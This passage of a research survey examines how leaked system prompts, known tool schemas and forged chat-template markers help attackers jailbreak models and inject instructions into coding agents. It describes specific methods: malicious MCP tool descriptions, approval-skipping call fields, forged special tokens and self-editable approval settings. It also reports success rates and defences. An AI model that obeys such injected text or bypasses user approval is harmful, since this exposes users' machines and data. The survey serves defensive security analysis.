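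Comparing a prompt with its older versions provides further hints. Breunig (2026) argues in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* that changes between versions reveal decisions about a product's design. A long new rule, such as Claude's passage on song lyrics, may mean that earlier measures did not work well enough.

### An early demonstration on GPT-4V

The best-known test of how much a leaked prompt helps a jailbreaker is now dated. In *Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts* (2023), Wu, Li and colleagues tried to get GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could interpret images, to name the people in 100 photographs of celebrities, which OpenAI had trained it to refuse to do. They extracted the system prompt, had a model use it to search for jailbreaks, and then improved the results by hand. An attempt counted as successful if GPT-4V gave any real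 person's name, even the wrong one.

| Approach | English | Chinese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two generic jailbreak techniques | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Automated search using the leaked prompt | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| The same, improved by hand | 99% | 82% | 54% |

In English, GPT-4V gave the correct name in 52% of cases after the automated search and in 95% after the improvements by hand.

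The 99% figure is little evidence of how much the leaked prompt helped, because the manual changes also added the generic techniques and an invented scenario, and the researchers did not test that whole combination without the leaked text. A smaller experiment gives better evidence. Within two rounds, the automated search produced a working jailbreak 27% of the time with the system prompt (the paper elsewhere gives 39%) and never without it. A longer search might have succeeded without the prompt, but the text clearly helped the attacker succeed sooner.

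Wu and colleagues also found that the attack could work with a paraphrase of the system prompt, and suggested that an attacker may need only the prompt's meaning. If so, hiding the exact wording gives little protection once people know roughly what the rules are.

The study also tested system prompts as a defence, on a different model, the open-source LLaVA-1.5. The larger version gave a name for 67.1% of photographs without safety rules in the prompt and 8.2% with them. For the smaller version, the share fell only from 76.5% to 63.5%. Asking the smaller version to state its content policy before answering cut its share to 1.8%, but the same step made the larger version slightly worse. These tests used direct requests, so they don't show how well the rules would withstand a jailbreak.

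### Evidence since then

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this comparison by trying the same jailbreak on a current chatbot with and without the system prompt. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It simulated an airline's customer-service agent and a dishonest customer who wanted something the airline's policy forbade. The attacking program, CRAFT, read the whole policy, picked out the relevant rules, and planned what the customer should claim and leave out. In the main test, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played both the customer and the agent.

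| Version of the customer | Success per attempt | At least one success in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Full CRAFT program | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Without the part that analysed the policy | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Without the part that planned the deception | 46.6% | 60.0% |
| Simply asking | 42.5% | 60.0% |

Analysing the policy raised the attack's success rate by about 15 percentage points. The difference was 12 conversations out of 80, covering only 20 different requests, so the true size of the effect is uncertain. Planning the deception mattered more than analysing the policy, and repeated attempts made up for some of the missing analysis. The attack relied on the agent believing the customer. Software that checked claims against the booking records would have stopped many of the lies, even if the customer had read the policy.

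Nakash and colleagues gave the attacker the complete policy and left partial or inferred knowledge for later work. That gap remained in November 2026. *PolicySniff* (2026) describes a way to use an agent's activity on a shared graphics processor to infer when the agent needs a person's approval. It measures how accurately the method recovers this rule, but notes that measuring how much knowing the rule helps an attacker would require running the same attack with and without that knowledge.

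The high success rates on GPT-4V are also a poor guide to today's models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (October 2026), published by the industry consortium MLCommons, compares the share of unsafe answers under attack with the share when the same requests are put plainly. Overall, the attacks raised the share of unsafe answers by only 7.57 percentage points. Three of the five large systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, possibly because they failed to understand some disguised requests or recognised them as jailbreaks. Attackers who know a product's rules might raise the share more than these attacks did, or better training might weaken both kinds of attack.

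### Working out the rules from refusals

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security advice, argues in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that the real risk comes from design mistakes, such as putting a password in the system prompt or relying on the model to enforce users' permissions, rather than from disclosure of the prompt itself. It adds that attackers will almost certainly work out many of the rules even without seeing the prompt, by using the product and watching how it responds.

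There is evidence that querying a model can reveal the broad outline of its rules. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Tulu-3, an open model whose public safety training data covers 36 topics it should refuse. An automated search using 1,000 prompts found 30 or 31 of them (the paper gives both figures), and asking the model to list its forbidden topics found about 28. Both methods found all 16 topics in the harm-related categories, such as privacy and misinformation.

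However, asking a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did not reveal political topics that the automated search found. The search also relied on writing the beginning of the model's answer, which many chat apps do not allow. Rager and colleagues recovered only a list of topics that models refuse because of their training, whereas a leaked prompt can also contain each rule's wording and exceptions.

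An attacker can imitate a safety system without learning its rules. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, trained a small model on responses from ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 for less than $85 in API fees. The paper reports a "rule matching rate" above 92%, but this came from a multiple-choice test about values and did not measure whether the researchers had recovered any actual rules. The copy was also much more permissive than the original, scoring 0.201 on one measure of toxic output against ChatGPT's 0.025 (lower is safer). An attacker can still use an imperfect copy to test ideas without the company noticing.

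Ordinary answers reveal more about a prompt for some questions than for others. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026), the choice of system prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in output similarity on average. It explained 42.9% on a set of math problems but only 1.7% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, where most prompts lead to similar answers.

Many jailbreakers may not need to reconstruct the rules. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) points out that jailbreakers can often see directly whether an attempt has worked. OpenAI's automated attacker in *GPT-Red* (2026) achieved all three of its goals against real agent systems despite having only partial information about how they worked.

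### What the leaked text saves

Learning from replies still takes queries, and a company can limit or inspect those. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) treats an attack as a learning process. Let Ξ stand for the unknown features of a system that an attacker could exploit, and Z for what the attacker observes over T turns. The amount learned is the mutual information between the two:

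$$I(\Xi; Z_{1:T}) = H(\Xi) - H(\Xi \mid Z_{1:T})$$

H measures uncertainty, so the formula gives the uncertainty before the conversation minus what remains afterwards. A defender can try to keep the gain from each query small, but limits on queries don't affect a leaked prompt, which lowers the uncertainty before the attacker sends any messages.

Monitoring can also catch some attackers while they are still learning the rules. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, which looks for the progressive pattern of queries in an extraction attack and blocks suspicious queries. Two attacks scored between 0.73 and 0.95 for exact recovery of the prompt when there was no defence. When AdvGuard was on, the text they recovered had a similarity in meaning to the prompt of at most 0.25. The test covered attempts to extract the prompt, and someone who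 infers rules from a few borderline requests spread over several accounts would probably be harder to detect.

The leaked text therefore saves the attacker time and lowers the risk of detection, but a rule that works only while it is secret is already weak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences against prompt injection based on how the prompt is written and arranged. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine defences, using an attacker that learned from the replies over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while an output check written in ordinary program code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

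Secrecy can still delay attackers. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) accepts that hiding how a system works can help protect it, but warns against making this the main protection. In one OWASP example, a bank chatbot's prompt gives a daily transfer limit of $5,000, and OWASP warns that attackers who learn the figure could get around it. They could do so if the model alone enforces the limit, but if the bank's payment system enforces it, a customer who reads the prompt learns only which transfers the bank will reject.

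## How known tool names and parameters help a prompt injection

An attacker usually cannot watch a prompt injection run, so knowing the victim's tools in advance should help a great deal. Experiments on coding agents show that it often does, though the benefit varies widely with the agent, the backend model and where the attacker's text appears.

### Why a matching request works better

Suppose the weather app gains a second tool, `send_alert`, which sends a storm warning to one of the user's contacts. It requires a `recipient` parameter and a `severity` parameter, which must be `low`, `medium` or `high`. An outsider who controls part of the weather data wants the app to send false warnings.

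Without the schema, the outsider can only describe the desired result, and the model has to choose the tool and its inputs. It might decide that it has no suitable tool, ask the user for missing details, or write a severity of `extreme`, which a parser that checks the schema would reject. An outsider who has read the schema can name the tool and supply an allowed value for each parameter, which makes these failures less likely. The schema also shows which goals are worth attempting. For example, planted text can't make this app delete the user's files, because the app has no tool for that.

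Style also matters, because a request in the product's own vocabulary looks more like a normal part of the task. Xie and colleagues adapted one basic attack text to six coding agents. For each agent, they added the name of its command-running tool, avoided phrasing it was likely to refuse, and matched the formatting of its instructions.

### What the parser checks

A well-aimed request helps an attacker only if the resulting call runs. The model provider's interface or the product's own code can check the call, but Lee and colleagues point out that no standard specifies which is responsible. A product that leaves the check to the interface will run any call the interface lets through.

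In two of the eight coding agents examined, planted text could trigger tools that the user had switched off. One of the two would write files even in read-only mode. The attacker only had to get the model to repeat a tool call with the right tags. This agent was open source, like four of the others, so anyone could look up the tags and tool names. Checking the call against the list of enabled tools would have stopped it, even if its format was exactly right.

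To run a command in the same agent, an attacker also had to know about one field in the command call. The model used this field to set whether the user had to approve the command, so the attacker could ask for a call that skipped approval. Lee and colleagues conclude that user approval is an unreliable safeguard when the model decides whether it is required. Ordinary program code, which does not follow instructions in planted text, can make that decision instead.

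Another agent stored its approval setting in a project file that it could edit without asking. Anyone who installs the product can find such a file, even if the hidden prompt doesn't mention it. By combining weaknesses like these, Lee and colleagues got five of the eight agents to run arbitrary commands without the user's approval. Vendors had fixed two of the 15 problems on the published list. They dismissed some other reports as intended behaviour, largely because the attack begins with something the user does, such as a web search.

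Anthropic has a counterpart to the `strict` setting in OpenAI's schemas. It uses a grammar, or set of formal rules, to constrain what the model can write in a tool call, according to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Tool search tool*. With this setting on, the weather app's model could not produce a severity of `extreme`.

Stricter format checks make the schema more valuable to an attacker because they reject requests that are only nearly right. A request built from the real schema passes every format check. Deciding whether the user may make the call requires an authorization check, which covers permissions as well as format.

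### How much the hidden prompt adds

*QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much knowing the hidden prompt helps an attacker. Most of the team also worked on the six-agent study. The attack used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that provides both the tools and their descriptions. In all eight agents that Lee and colleagues examined, these descriptions entered the model's context without any further action by the user. A malicious description could therefore influence an agent even if the user didn't need the tool.

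The attacker in *QueryIPI* offers one such tool and wants the agent to run a certain command on the user's computer, whatever the user asks for. A program wrote the malicious descriptions, tested them and revised them. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, to simulate five agents, each with the leaked hidden prompt of a different product. They tested each agent on 100 cases, pairing each of ten commands with ten user questions, and counted how often the agent's first reply issued the command.

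They then varied what the attacker knew. In one condition the program had no hidden prompts. In another it had related but not identical prompts from a public collection, as if the attacker had found an outdated copy online. In the main experiment it had the full text of the real prompts.

| Simulated agent | No hidden prompt | Related public prompts | Full hidden prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 61% | 79% | 71% |
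| Copilot | 34% | 85% | 70% |
| Cursor | 6% | 80% | 93% |
| Trae | 1% | 76% | 73% |
| Windsurf | 0% | 35% | 43% |
| Average | 20% | 71% | 70% |

Access to the prompt raised average success by about 50 percentage points, and a related copy helped about as much as the exact text. The one-point difference between those two averages is too small to be meaningful, because results for individual agents differ by up to 15 points in either direction and the program worked partly at random.

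The benefit varied widely between agents. An attacker who knew nothing about Cline's prompt succeeded 61% of the time, and knowing the full text added only ten percentage points. On Trae, the same attacker succeeded in one case out of 100, and knowing the full text added 72 points. The paper does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the program's general instructions already used a common name for a command-running tool. An agent whose tool had that name would be easier to attack for someone who hadn't seen its prompt.

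The experiment also can't show how much of the gain came from tool names. The attacker received either the whole hidden prompt or none of it, and the prompt also included the agent's safety rules, approval policy and style. When an agent refused, for instance, the program could look up which rule had probably caused the refusal. Separating these effects would require a test in which the attacker knew only the schema or only the rules.

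The 100 cases per agent share ten commands, so they are less varied than they may seem. Most of these commands only wait or report something, such as the current user's name. An agent might be more likely to refuse a command that does obvious damage.

### From simulated agents to real ones

All the figures in the table come from attacks tuned on two user questions. With eight questions and the full prompt, average success in simulation rose to 87%. The researchers then tried the resulting descriptions on the five real products, where average success fell to 50%. The success rate was 72% on Trae, 63% on Cursor and 41% on Copilot.

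Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to the products' own defences and to other differences between the simulation and the real products. The success rate of a handwritten description adapted from the six-agent study fell much further, from 50% in simulation to 2% on the real products. Results from simulated agents are therefore a poor guide to success rates in practice. *QueryIPI* compared attacks with and without the hidden prompt only in simulation, so its 50% success rate on real products shows that the attack can work on them but not how much the prompt contributed.

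The attacker also needs to know which backend model the victim uses. *QueryIPI* tuned its tool descriptions on Claude Sonnet 4, and when the simulated agents ran on other models, average success fell to 26% (40% with GPT-5, 21% with Grok 4 and 16% with Gemini 2.5 Pro). On Copilot, it fell from 85% to 1% or less with all three. *QueryIPI* attributes this to Copilot's prompt, which ran all the tool descriptions together in one unstructured line, so the attack depended on how Claude Sonnet 4 read that line. On Cline, the attack had a 95% success rate with both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Many coding agents let the user choose the model, so even an attacker with an exact copy of the prompt may have to guess which model is in use.

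A filter based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, blocked none of the attacks. The filter was set to block any description that scored above the median for a sample of genuine tool descriptions. The attack descriptions averaged 59, while the genuine ones averaged 1,423, presumably because genuine descriptions contain more terse technical text.

### Taking over six coding agents

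In the six-agent study, all the takeover tests were on real products. The details used to tailor the attack came from hidden prompts that the models had copied into tool-call arguments.

Here too, the victim has connected the agent to a malicious outside tool. To show this is realistic, the researchers cite a survey of 67,057 MCP servers in six public registries. It found that community servers received minimal security checks, and that 212 servers were open to one kind of takeover by outsiders and 304 to another.

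In each test, the user asked for a maze game. The researchers made up to ten attempts for each combination of agent and model, and counted a success when the agent called its command-running tool with the attacker's command. They compared two versions, one of which put the whole attack in the malicious tool's description. The other used the description only to get the agent to call the tool, and put the request to run the command in the tool's result.

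On the older releases, the version that used the tool's result succeeded at least once with each of the 25 combinations of agent and model. Its average success rate across them was 73%, compared with 10% for the version that relied on the description alone. The two versions had much the same content, so knowledge of an agent's tools helped the attack far more when it was used in the result than in the description. Xie and colleagues suggest that models treat a description mostly as documentation. A result arrives at the end of the context and normally determines what the agent does next.

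The study has no condition without the leaked details, so, unlike *QueryIPI*, it can't measure how much they helped. A comparison with generic attack text from AgentDojo gives a rough hint. The researchers changed that text's goal to running a command and put it in the description. The generic text never worked on the older releases, while their tailored text in the same place worked 10% of the time. But the two texts differed in much more than tool names.

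The recovered prompts for Trae and Cline restricted commands from outside sources unless the user confirmed them, while Cursor's had no such rule. Xie and colleagues think this explains why the attack worked less often on Trae and Cline. Their table supports this mainly for GPT-5, where the attack succeeded 20% of the time on Trae and Cline and 90% on Cursor. With Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it succeeded 80% to 100% of the time on all three agents, so those models seem not to have followed the rule.

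As a further safeguard, Claude Code sent commands to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for a safety check before running them. In the case the study describes, Haiku received only the command, without the attacker's explanations, and correctly flagged it as an injection. But its verdict went back to the main model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose input included the attacker's text. Sonnet treated the warning as a false alarm and ran the command. The attack would have failed if the software had treated Haiku's verdict as final.

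Checking the tools themselves looks more promising. Two scanners that look for suspicious patterns in tool definitions and call records flagged the attack on all six agents. But the researchers had not tried to hide the attack, and they leave open whether a disguised version would get past the scanners.

### Loading tool descriptions on demand

Newer releases of Cursor and Claude Code no longer put the full description of every outside tool in the model's context. Anthropic's documentation explains how developers can do the same in their own products. For the weather app's second tool, the definition would look like this:

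```json
{
  "name": "send_alert",
  "description": "Send a storm warning to one contact.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "recipient": {"type": "string"},
      "severity": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["low", "medium", "high"]
      }
    },
    "required": ["recipient", "severity"]
  },
  "defer_loading": true
}
```

Anthropic's `input_schema` does the job of `parameters` in OpenAI's format. The last line tells the interface to keep the definition out of the model's context until the model needs it. The process has four steps:

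1. The app sends all its tool definitions with every request, but the model at first sees only a search tool and the definitions without `defer_loading`.
2. If the model needs another tool, it writes a search query. The search covers the names and descriptions of tools and of their parameters.
3. The interface returns up to five matches by default and adds their full definitions to the conversation.
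4. The model chooses one of these tools and calls it in the usual way.

The documentation presents this as a way to save space and help the model choose the right tool. According to Anthropic, the tool definitions for a typical set of five services take up about 55,000 tokens, and searching usually cuts this by more than 85%. Cursor gives a similar reason for its version, which Katz describes in *Dynamic context discovery*. The model at first gets little more than the names of outside tools and can look up their descriptions in a folder. In a trial, this reduced total tokens by 46.9% in sessions that used an outside tool.

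Loading tool descriptions on demand improves security as a side effect. *QueryIPI* could attack an agent whatever the user asked because the malicious description was in every conversation. With on-demand loading, the attacker has to wait for a request that leads the model to the malicious tool. A search that finds the tool still gives the model its full description.

Loading on demand keeps an attacker's tool description out of most conversations, but it does not hide the developer's own tools. An attacker can still learn the name and parameters of a command-running tool from public code or a leaked prompt, and use them in a web page that the agent reads.

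Some settings turn the protection off. According to Anthropic, Claude Code always loads outside tools that carry a certain mark, and it turns off tool search in sessions configured for HIPAA, the US law on health data. GitHub lets users of Copilot's command-line version exempt a server from deferred loading. A custom Copilot agent that lists its tools by name also loads them all at once, unless its author chooses otherwise. These choices are reasonable for speed and reliability, but they put outside tool descriptions back in the model's context from the start, where an attacker can use them.

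### Did the design or the models stop the attack?

In the six-agent study, the researchers repeated the attack on newer releases of four of the agents, with the same two backend models. The table shows the success rates for the version of the attack that used the tool's result.

| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4, older to newer release | Claude Sonnet 4.5, older to newer release | Design of the newer release |
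|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 100% to 10% | 100% to 20% | Leaves out full descriptions |
| Claude Code | 60% to 0% | 70% to 0% | Leaves out full descriptions |
| Cline | 100% to 90% | 100% to 100% | No comparable change |
| Windsurf | 60% to 50% | 90% to 100% | No comparable change |

With the same model, the attack almost stopped working on the two agents that had changed their design and worked about as often as before on the other two. Ten attempts with one user request are too few to give precise rates, but chance alone would not explain a drop from ten successes to one. The new releases may have differed in other ways, so the change in loading is probably the main cause but may not be the only one.

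From this and the results for newer models, Xie and colleagues conclude that keeping full descriptions out of the prompt is the decisive defence, and that better-trained models help but are not enough. They write that agents without the new design remain exposed whatever the backend model, but their own results contradict this. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, the attack failed in every attempt on Cline and Windsurf, although neither agent had the new design. With GPT-5.5, it succeeded in only 20% and 10% of attempts on these agents.

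The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro fit the researchers' claim much better. With that model, the attack succeeded in every attempt on Cline, Windsurf and Trae, but in only 30% of attempts on Cursor. In these tests, a resistant model could stop the attack on an agent that loaded everything, and the new design gave substantial but incomplete protection to an agent with a more compliant model. A developer who lets users choose among models has good reason to want both a resistant model and the new design.

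The study also describes no attack made for the new design. The zeros show that an attack built around descriptions fails when the model doesn't see them, but an attacker who adapted to the change might do better.

### When attackers know the exact call

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition hosted by the security company Gray Swan. 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in scenarios where agents wrote code, used other tools or operated a computer screen. Each participant wrote text for one place that an outsider could control, such as an email or a product review. To succeed, the text had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, not reveal it in the final answer.

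Participants knew the exact tool call they had to trigger, including its arguments. They could see the conversation so far and which tools the agent had already used, but not the full tool definitions. The harmful action was always related to the agent's current work. In one scenario, participants had to make an assistant that was checking for urgent emails mark a message about a contract deadline as read.

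Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks worked less often in coding scenarios (2.5%) than in those with other tools (4.8%). These rates are not directly comparable to the 50% that *QueryIPI* reached on real products, because the competition counted every failed experiment by hundreds of people and usually required concealment, while *QueryIPI* tested finished attacks and did not require it.

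Some participants wrote out the tool call in their planted text. These attempts succeeded 3.8% of the time, compared with 3.2% for all attempts, so spelling out the call added little. The comparison doesn't measure the value of knowing the call, because every participant knew it.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks. Real attackers would usually know less and would have to find out details such as tool names and email IDs themselves. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off extra filters. Attacks on even the most resistant model, Opus 4.5, succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and successes against every model kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate as people made more attempts.

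Successful attacks were often reusable. When the organisers reran attacks that had worked on Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, a much higher rate than *QueryIPI* achieved when it switched models. An attacker who installs a copy of the victim's product can test attacks in private and then send only the text that worked.

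## How copied message markers pass for real ones

An injected request that names the right tool still reaches the model inside a tool message, which ranks lowest in the instruction hierarchy. In role spoofing, the attacker tries to get around this by adding text that looks like the end of the tool's message and the start of one from the user or developer. The model may then obey whatever follows. In the weather app, a forecast could contain such text, followed by a request for a false storm warning.

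*SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt injections, calls the imitation of message markers structural spoofing and defines it as an attack on the apparent source of a text. The imitation can be a crude plain-text label or an exact copy of the model's own markers. An exact copy requires knowledge of the chat template, which is public for open-weight models.

### What the template adds to an attack

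In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) measured how much a copied template helps an attacker. They planted instructions in tool results, first as plain text with an opening line that demanded attention. They then put the same words inside the target model's own markers, so that the text appeared to come from the system and the user. The attacker could not see the user's request or the hidden prompt. On AgentDojo's Slack, travel and banking tasks, the average success rate across six open-weight models was 5.18% with plain text and 32.05% with the markers.

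| Model | Plain text | Model's own template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17.5% | 54.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.3% | 51.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 5.9% | 29.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 20.3% |
| Grok-2 (2024) | 6.1% | 19.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0% | 17.2% |

The average rose from 15.13% to 45.90% on InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark that checks whether a model calls the attacker's tool after reading a poisoned tool result. The attack also interfered with the user's own task. Qwen3 completed 80.7% of the AgentDojo tasks without an attack, 50.9% under the plain-text attack and 28.3% under the attack that used Qwen3's own template.

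Some models were vulnerable mainly to attacks that copied their own markers. Attacks using GLM-4.5's own template succeeded against it in 20.3% of cases, while those using any other model's template succeeded in at most 3.3%. But Qwen3 was also vulnerable to Kimi K2's template, which resembles Qwen3's and worked 47.0% of the time.

Keeping a template secret may not help much if the same company has published a similar one. With the gpt-oss template, attack success against GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024, rose from 6.4% to 40.1%. With Grok-2's template, success against Grok-3 rose from 8.2% to 37.0%. Gemma 3's template made little difference against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.2% to 10.3%). An attacker who does not know the backend model can also put several templates into one text. Chang and colleagues tried this on three models, and it beat plain text on all of them.

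The researchers ran these experiments through a hosted service, so they could not see how its tokenizers treated the copied markers. The models may have received real special tokens, or only ordinary text that looked like them.

### The same characters as one token or several

A tokenizer should break a marker's characters into ordinary tokens when they come from outside the chat template. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that vLLM, a common program for running open-weight models, does not do this by default. They put the characters of six markers into user messages and tool results, and all six reached the model as real special tokens. An outsider who can write on a web page that such a system reads can therefore produce the same tokens as the chat template.

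Qwen3's opening marker, for example, has twelve characters, which can reach the model as one special token or six ordinary ones. Both versions convert back into the same text, so they look identical in a log of the conversation. An attacker can choose the characters but not how they are tokenized, which the company running the model controls. Zhan and colleagues used this difference in tokenization to measure how much of an attack's success depends on the special tokens themselves. For each family of models, they wrote one forged passage in which the tool's message seems to end and a system message seems to begin, and gave the models several versions of it.

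| Version | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Reserved | Each copied marker as one special token |
| Split | The same characters as ordinary tokens |
| Matched | Each copied marker as one special token, with ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result cut into smaller pieces |
| Plaintext | The same instruction with speakers named in plain words and no markers |

The Matched version is a control for length. Splitting the markers removes the special tokens, but it also adds between 7 and 33 tokens to the input, and an unusual division into tokens can change a model's behaviour by itself. In the Matched version, the researchers cut up just enough ordinary words to make the input as long as the Split version. The two then have the same characters and the same number of tokens, and differ in whether the markers are special tokens. The measure of interest is the difference between their attack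 success rates (ASR):

$$\Delta = \mathrm{ASR}(\text{Matched}) - \mathrm{ASR}(\text{Split})$$

Zhan and colleagues call Δ the identity gap. They measured it on 400 InjecAgent cases where the attacker wanted a harmful action and 400 where the attacker wanted the user's data. An attack succeeded if the model's next output called the attacker's tool. They ran each test three to five times and accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run. The first three columns of results below are for harmful actions.

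| Model | Matched | Split | Plaintext | Gap, harmful actions | Gap, data theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 points | 50.2 points |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 points | 65.5 points |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 points | 39.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 points | 0.5 points (not significant) |

The extra tokens made little difference, since the Matched version was always within 1.7 points of the Reserved version. The special tokens added 39 to 66 points on three of the four families. Without the special tokens, the forged template did worse than plain words on Llama-3.1.

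On Qwen3-8B, by contrast, the split markers still worked 75.3% of the time, far more often than plain words, so most of the effect came from how the markers looked. This model normally writes out some reasoning before it acts. When the researchers turned the reasoning off, the Split version's success rate fell to 35.8%, while the versions with special tokens did slightly better than before. The gap grew from 8 points to 50. Zhan and colleagues infer that a special token makes the model treat what follows as a new message straight away. Without one, they think, the model has to infer from the text that a new message has started, and reasoning helps it make that mistake. The larger Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern, with a gap of 17.6 points with reasoning and 34.7 without.

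The result for Qwen3-8B also explains an apparent contradiction with earlier work. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) split the markers into single characters on the same model and found that the probability of the attacker's tool call barely changed, from 100.00% to 99.99%. They looked only at cases where the attack already worked, and Zhan and colleagues found that in such cases the probability is so close to 100% that it has almost no room to fall. When Zhan and colleagues counted successful attacks instead, splitting the markers in the same way lowered the attack's success rate by 54 points on Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3.1, even the probability fell by 40 points.

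### Where a special token gets its influence

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that it learns during training. Zhan and colleagues replaced only the vectors at the marker positions in the forged passage. When they used the vector of a different special token, the attack worked about as well as before, succeeding 96.1% of the time on Llama-3.1 and 86.9% on Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3.1, the vector of the most similar ordinary token worked just as well (98.4%), but the average of the vectors for the pieces the marker splits into did much worse (58.4%). The attack's success therefore depends on what the model has learned to associate with the vector, and a token outside the reserved list can have a vector that works too.

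Models seem to acquire this habit when developers train them to hold conversations. The researchers compared three models before and after that training, measuring how strongly each favoured the attacker's tool over the user's. Special tokens gave the attacker an advantage over split ones on all three models after the training, but on none before it. This is probably because the conversations in the training data contain special tokens only where a message really starts or ends, so nothing in them teaches a model that the tokens can be faked.

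The gap was smaller in longer tasks. In AgentDojo, where an attack succeeds only if the agent completes the attacker's whole task, the gap was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 points on Qwen3-32B across 409 pairs of user and attacker tasks. Far fewer attacks succeed there, which limits how large the gap can be. On Llama-3.1, attack success in the banking tasks fell from 22.5% with special tokens to 6.7% with split ones.

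### Closed models and text that only resembles a marker

Zhan and colleagues studied models that people run on their own servers. A company that offers a closed model can prevent outside text from producing real special tokens. Edelman and colleagues tested whether this protection is enough, using forged markers that reached the models only as ordinary text.

For each model, they drew more than a hundred random pairs of AgentDojo's office tasks, one for the user and one for the attacker. In the control condition, the user asked for their own task and, once the model had finished it, asked for the attacker's task too. In the injection condition, the user asked only for their own task, and the attacker's request arrived in a tool result, inside a forged exchange between user and model. The ratio in the table is the success rate in the injection condition divided by the success rate in the control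 condition.

| Model | User asks openly | Disguised request | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

Opus 5 carried out few of the injected tasks, but it carried out about as few when the user asked for them openly, so the disguise seems to have worked nearly every time. The rate for injected tasks was slightly higher, but the difference is within the margin of error, so the researchers doubt that Opus 5 is really more likely to carry out injected requests.

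They also built a simpler test in which the user's and the attacker's tasks came from the same list, such as adding a meeting to a calendar or forwarding an email. Some of the tasks called for caution, such as wiring the total of an invoice to an outside account. All six models did at least 95% of the tasks correctly when there was no attack. The disguised requests succeeded at least 98.5% of the time on five of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 5, and 72.5% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

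In both tests, the tool passed on outside text exactly as written, which favoured the attacker. Many tools escape this text first, replacing certain characters with codes. In JSON, for instance, a line break becomes a backslash followed by the letter n, so a forged marker can no longer sit on its own line as a real one might. AgentDojo normally uses YAML, another data format with escaping rules.

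Edelman and colleagues therefore repeated the AgentDojo test with escaping on two of the models. With YAML, the disguised requests still worked 86.6% as often as open ones on GPT-5.4, but the attack failed on Opus 5. With JSON, the ratio was 82.6% on GPT-5.4 and 83.6% on Opus 5. These ratios are uncertain by at most ±10 points. Escaping is worth having because it is easy to add and YAML did protect Opus 5, but the attack worked on the same model with JSON, so the protection depends on details a developer could hardly predict.

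### Why both results can be true

Zhan and colleagues found that an attack on most open models is much less effective without special tokens. Edelman and colleagues found that an attack without them can work almost as well as a real request from the user. The two tests used different models and measured different things. Zhan's identity gap is the advantage of a real special token over a copy made of ordinary tokens, while Edelman's ratio compares a disguised request with a real one.

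The quality of the forgery also matters. Edelman and colleagues suggest that a correctly built attack works without special tokens, and their forged exchange fitted into the real conversation around it. Zhan and colleagues mostly used one fixed passage per model family. When they tried a different passage on Qwen3-8B, it succeeded about 94% of the time with or without special tokens. But on Llama-3.1, none of their three passages succeeded more than 45.4% of the time once they had split the markers, so a better forgery does not make up for missing special tokens on every model.

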